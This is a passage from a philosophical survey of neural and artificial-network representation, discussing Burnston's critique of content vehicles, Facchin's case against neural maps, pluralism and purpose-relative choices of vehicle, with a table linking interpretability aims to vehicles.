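In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston criticises the assumption that distinct parts of a system carry distinct contents and pass them on in the order an algorithm requires. The main example is a 2013 study by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched moving dots of two colours and looked left or right to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. Most of the cells recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice.

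Mante and colleagues used principal components analysis to reduce the population's activity to 12 dimensions, and found an axis for each of the four variables. Motion and colour both affected the activity whatever the cue was, but only the relevant one consistently drove it towards a particular choice. They then trained a recurrent network on the task and gave it brief pulses of input. When the cue made colour relevant, a pulse of motion disturbed the activity only temporarily, while a pulse of colour moved it to a new position on the path towards a choice. When motion was relevant, the effects reversed.

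Shea interprets the system as having one vehicle for the cue and another that varies along two dimensions, motion and colour. Burnston asks why we shouldn't count three vehicles, or one vehicle with three dimensions, and sees nothing in the population that favours one count over the others. The system also has no separate stages, since the population has a position on all four axes at every moment.

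Burnston is still a vehicle realist. He holds that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each content has a distinct effect on the system's activity, and if these effects enable the system to perform its task. The vehicles can share all their cells. By this definition, the red detector has a vehicle for colour but not for shape, because shape's distinct effect on the hidden layer contributes nothing to the task.

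The argument about parts also applies to artificial networks. Even with complete access to Mante and colleagues' recurrent network, we can't tell whether motion and colour are two vehicles or two dimensions of one. No intervention could settle this, because both descriptions refer to the same axes and predict the same results, so the question also seems fairly harmless. The argument about stages applies less well, because the red detector computes its hidden layer before its output and a transformer's layers also run in a fixed order, although the residual stream can carry old contents forward alongside new ones.

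### Facchin's case against neural maps

Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, has a narrower target, the claim that brains contain structural representations, which work like maps. Facchin adopts four conditions from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski:

- the vehicle has a structure similar to that of its target;
- this similarity guides the system's actions;
- it can do so while the target isn't affecting the vehicle; and
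- the system can detect errors in the representation.

Facchin understands the first condition strictly, so each relevant part of the vehicle must correspond to one part of the target. A single neuron's response has no obvious parts that could correspond to parts of a target. The sensory cortex contains a map of the body, but the map's layout doesn't seem to guide behaviour. In one experiment, rats had infrared sensors connected to this part of the brain. They learned faster when the connections followed the map's layout, but eventually found infrared lights equally well either way. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because changing the layout also changed which sensor each neuron received signals from.

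Each neuron in such a map also tends to respond to several things, as if one dot on a map stood for both Paris and Rome. Connections have the same problem, since many contents overlap in them. Facchin also argues that the points in an activation space cannot be parts of one vehicle because, as Simms noted, they never all exist at once.

In artificial networks, the objection that one neuron can have several contents applies to polysemantic units. It applies less clearly to directions, which can separate properties that the units mix. Mallory's concession that vehicles and contents need not match one to one doesn't answer the objection, because Mallory allows two vehicles to share a content, while Facchin's problem is that a single vehicle has several.

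The objection about timing holds for a network that processes one input at a time, such as the red detector, but not for some structures in a transformer. The activation vectors for different words in a text can exist at the same time, and attention compares them. The rows of the embedding matrix, one for each token, also all exist at once. These structures could therefore have the parts that Facchin requires. They would still have to resemble something in the world in a way that guides what the model does, and Williams finds only limited evidence for that.

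Even if Facchin is right about brains, other kinds of vehicle are possible. Facchin suggests that a single neuron's response is better understood as an indicator, which signals that something is present without reproducing its structure.

### Several vehicles, or an open concept

Pluralists hold that a network can have several kinds of vehicle, perhaps with different contents. Mallory compares a network with a natural language, in which words refer to objects, whole sentences can be true or false, and other devices mark whether something is a question or a command. Pluralism doesn't solve Mace's separate problem of indeterminacy, which is that we can't tell which candidate carries a given content. Pluralism also needs further conditions, such as the one Mallory sets for relations between activations, or it could accept almost anything as a vehicle.

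Others worry that the concept of representation is too vague to be useful. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers were unsure which brain activity counts as representation. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept* that the vagueness is unavoidable for now. Neuroscientists use the concept to look for explanations of abilities such as memory and perception. They don't yet know whether these explanations will involve single neurons, networks or processes that unfold over time, so a strict definition might rule out the right one.

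Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa don't accept every use of the term "representation". Cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light, which is why pressing on your eye can make you see flashes. Scientists still say that the cells represent light, because only the response to light belongs to the visual function they want to explain. A commenter on Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's blog post asked how scientists will recognise success if they can't yet specify what they are looking for. This is less of a problem for artificial networks, where researchers can at least check whether an explanation predicts the effects of new inputs and interventions. They can also say whether they mean that a state carries information or that the network uses it, so they have less excuse for leaving this ambiguous.

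Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI researchers and cognitive scientists have fundamentally different concepts of representation. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, the concepts differ over content, misrepresentation and use. This fits engineers' habit of calling any hidden layer's activity a representation. Artificial networks may still have representations in cognitive science's stricter sense, because researchers can test a network for misrepresentation and use, as Harding proposes.

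### Choosing a vehicle for a purpose

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, recommends asking what talk of representation does for scientists before asking what representation is. Someone who found a computer on a beach would probably describe its electrical states as 1s and 0s, because they could then use logic to model the circuits. Similarly, researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculations, describe its pin-and-slot part in terms of an irregularity in the Moon's motion. Richmond thinks such descriptions can help us understand the device whether or not it represents the Moon in a philosopher's sense.

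This approach lets the choice of vehicle depend on the purpose, but facts about the network still limit the choice. To explain why the red detector called one object red, we should look at its hidden activity, and to stop it from responding to red in future, we should change its weights. These choices don't conflict, because they serve different purposes and rely on the same causal structure. The direction (1, −1) would be the wrong choice for either purpose.

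The table applies this reasoning to five common aims. For editing, "vehicle" may be too strong a term for the weights, because they can store an association without representing it.

| Aim | Vehicle it favours | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one output | Activity along particular directions during that run, and the attention scores between positions | Later layers use this activity, and interventions on it produce states that could normally occur |
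| Comparing models | Clusters of activation vectors, or the relations between them | Both models receive matching inputs, and the researcher can justify which differences to ignore |
| Editing knowledge | Weights or parameter components | The edited part affects the fact in many contexts and little else, and no other part restores the old answer |
| Detecting a state during use | Activity along a direction that a probe can read | The direction keeps its meaning outside the probe's training data, and the model can't easily be in the same state without this activity |
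| Explaining an agent with external memory | The note between sessions, and both the note and the resulting activity while the agent reads it | The agent's behaviour depends on what the note says, and errors in the note lead to matching errors in behaviour |
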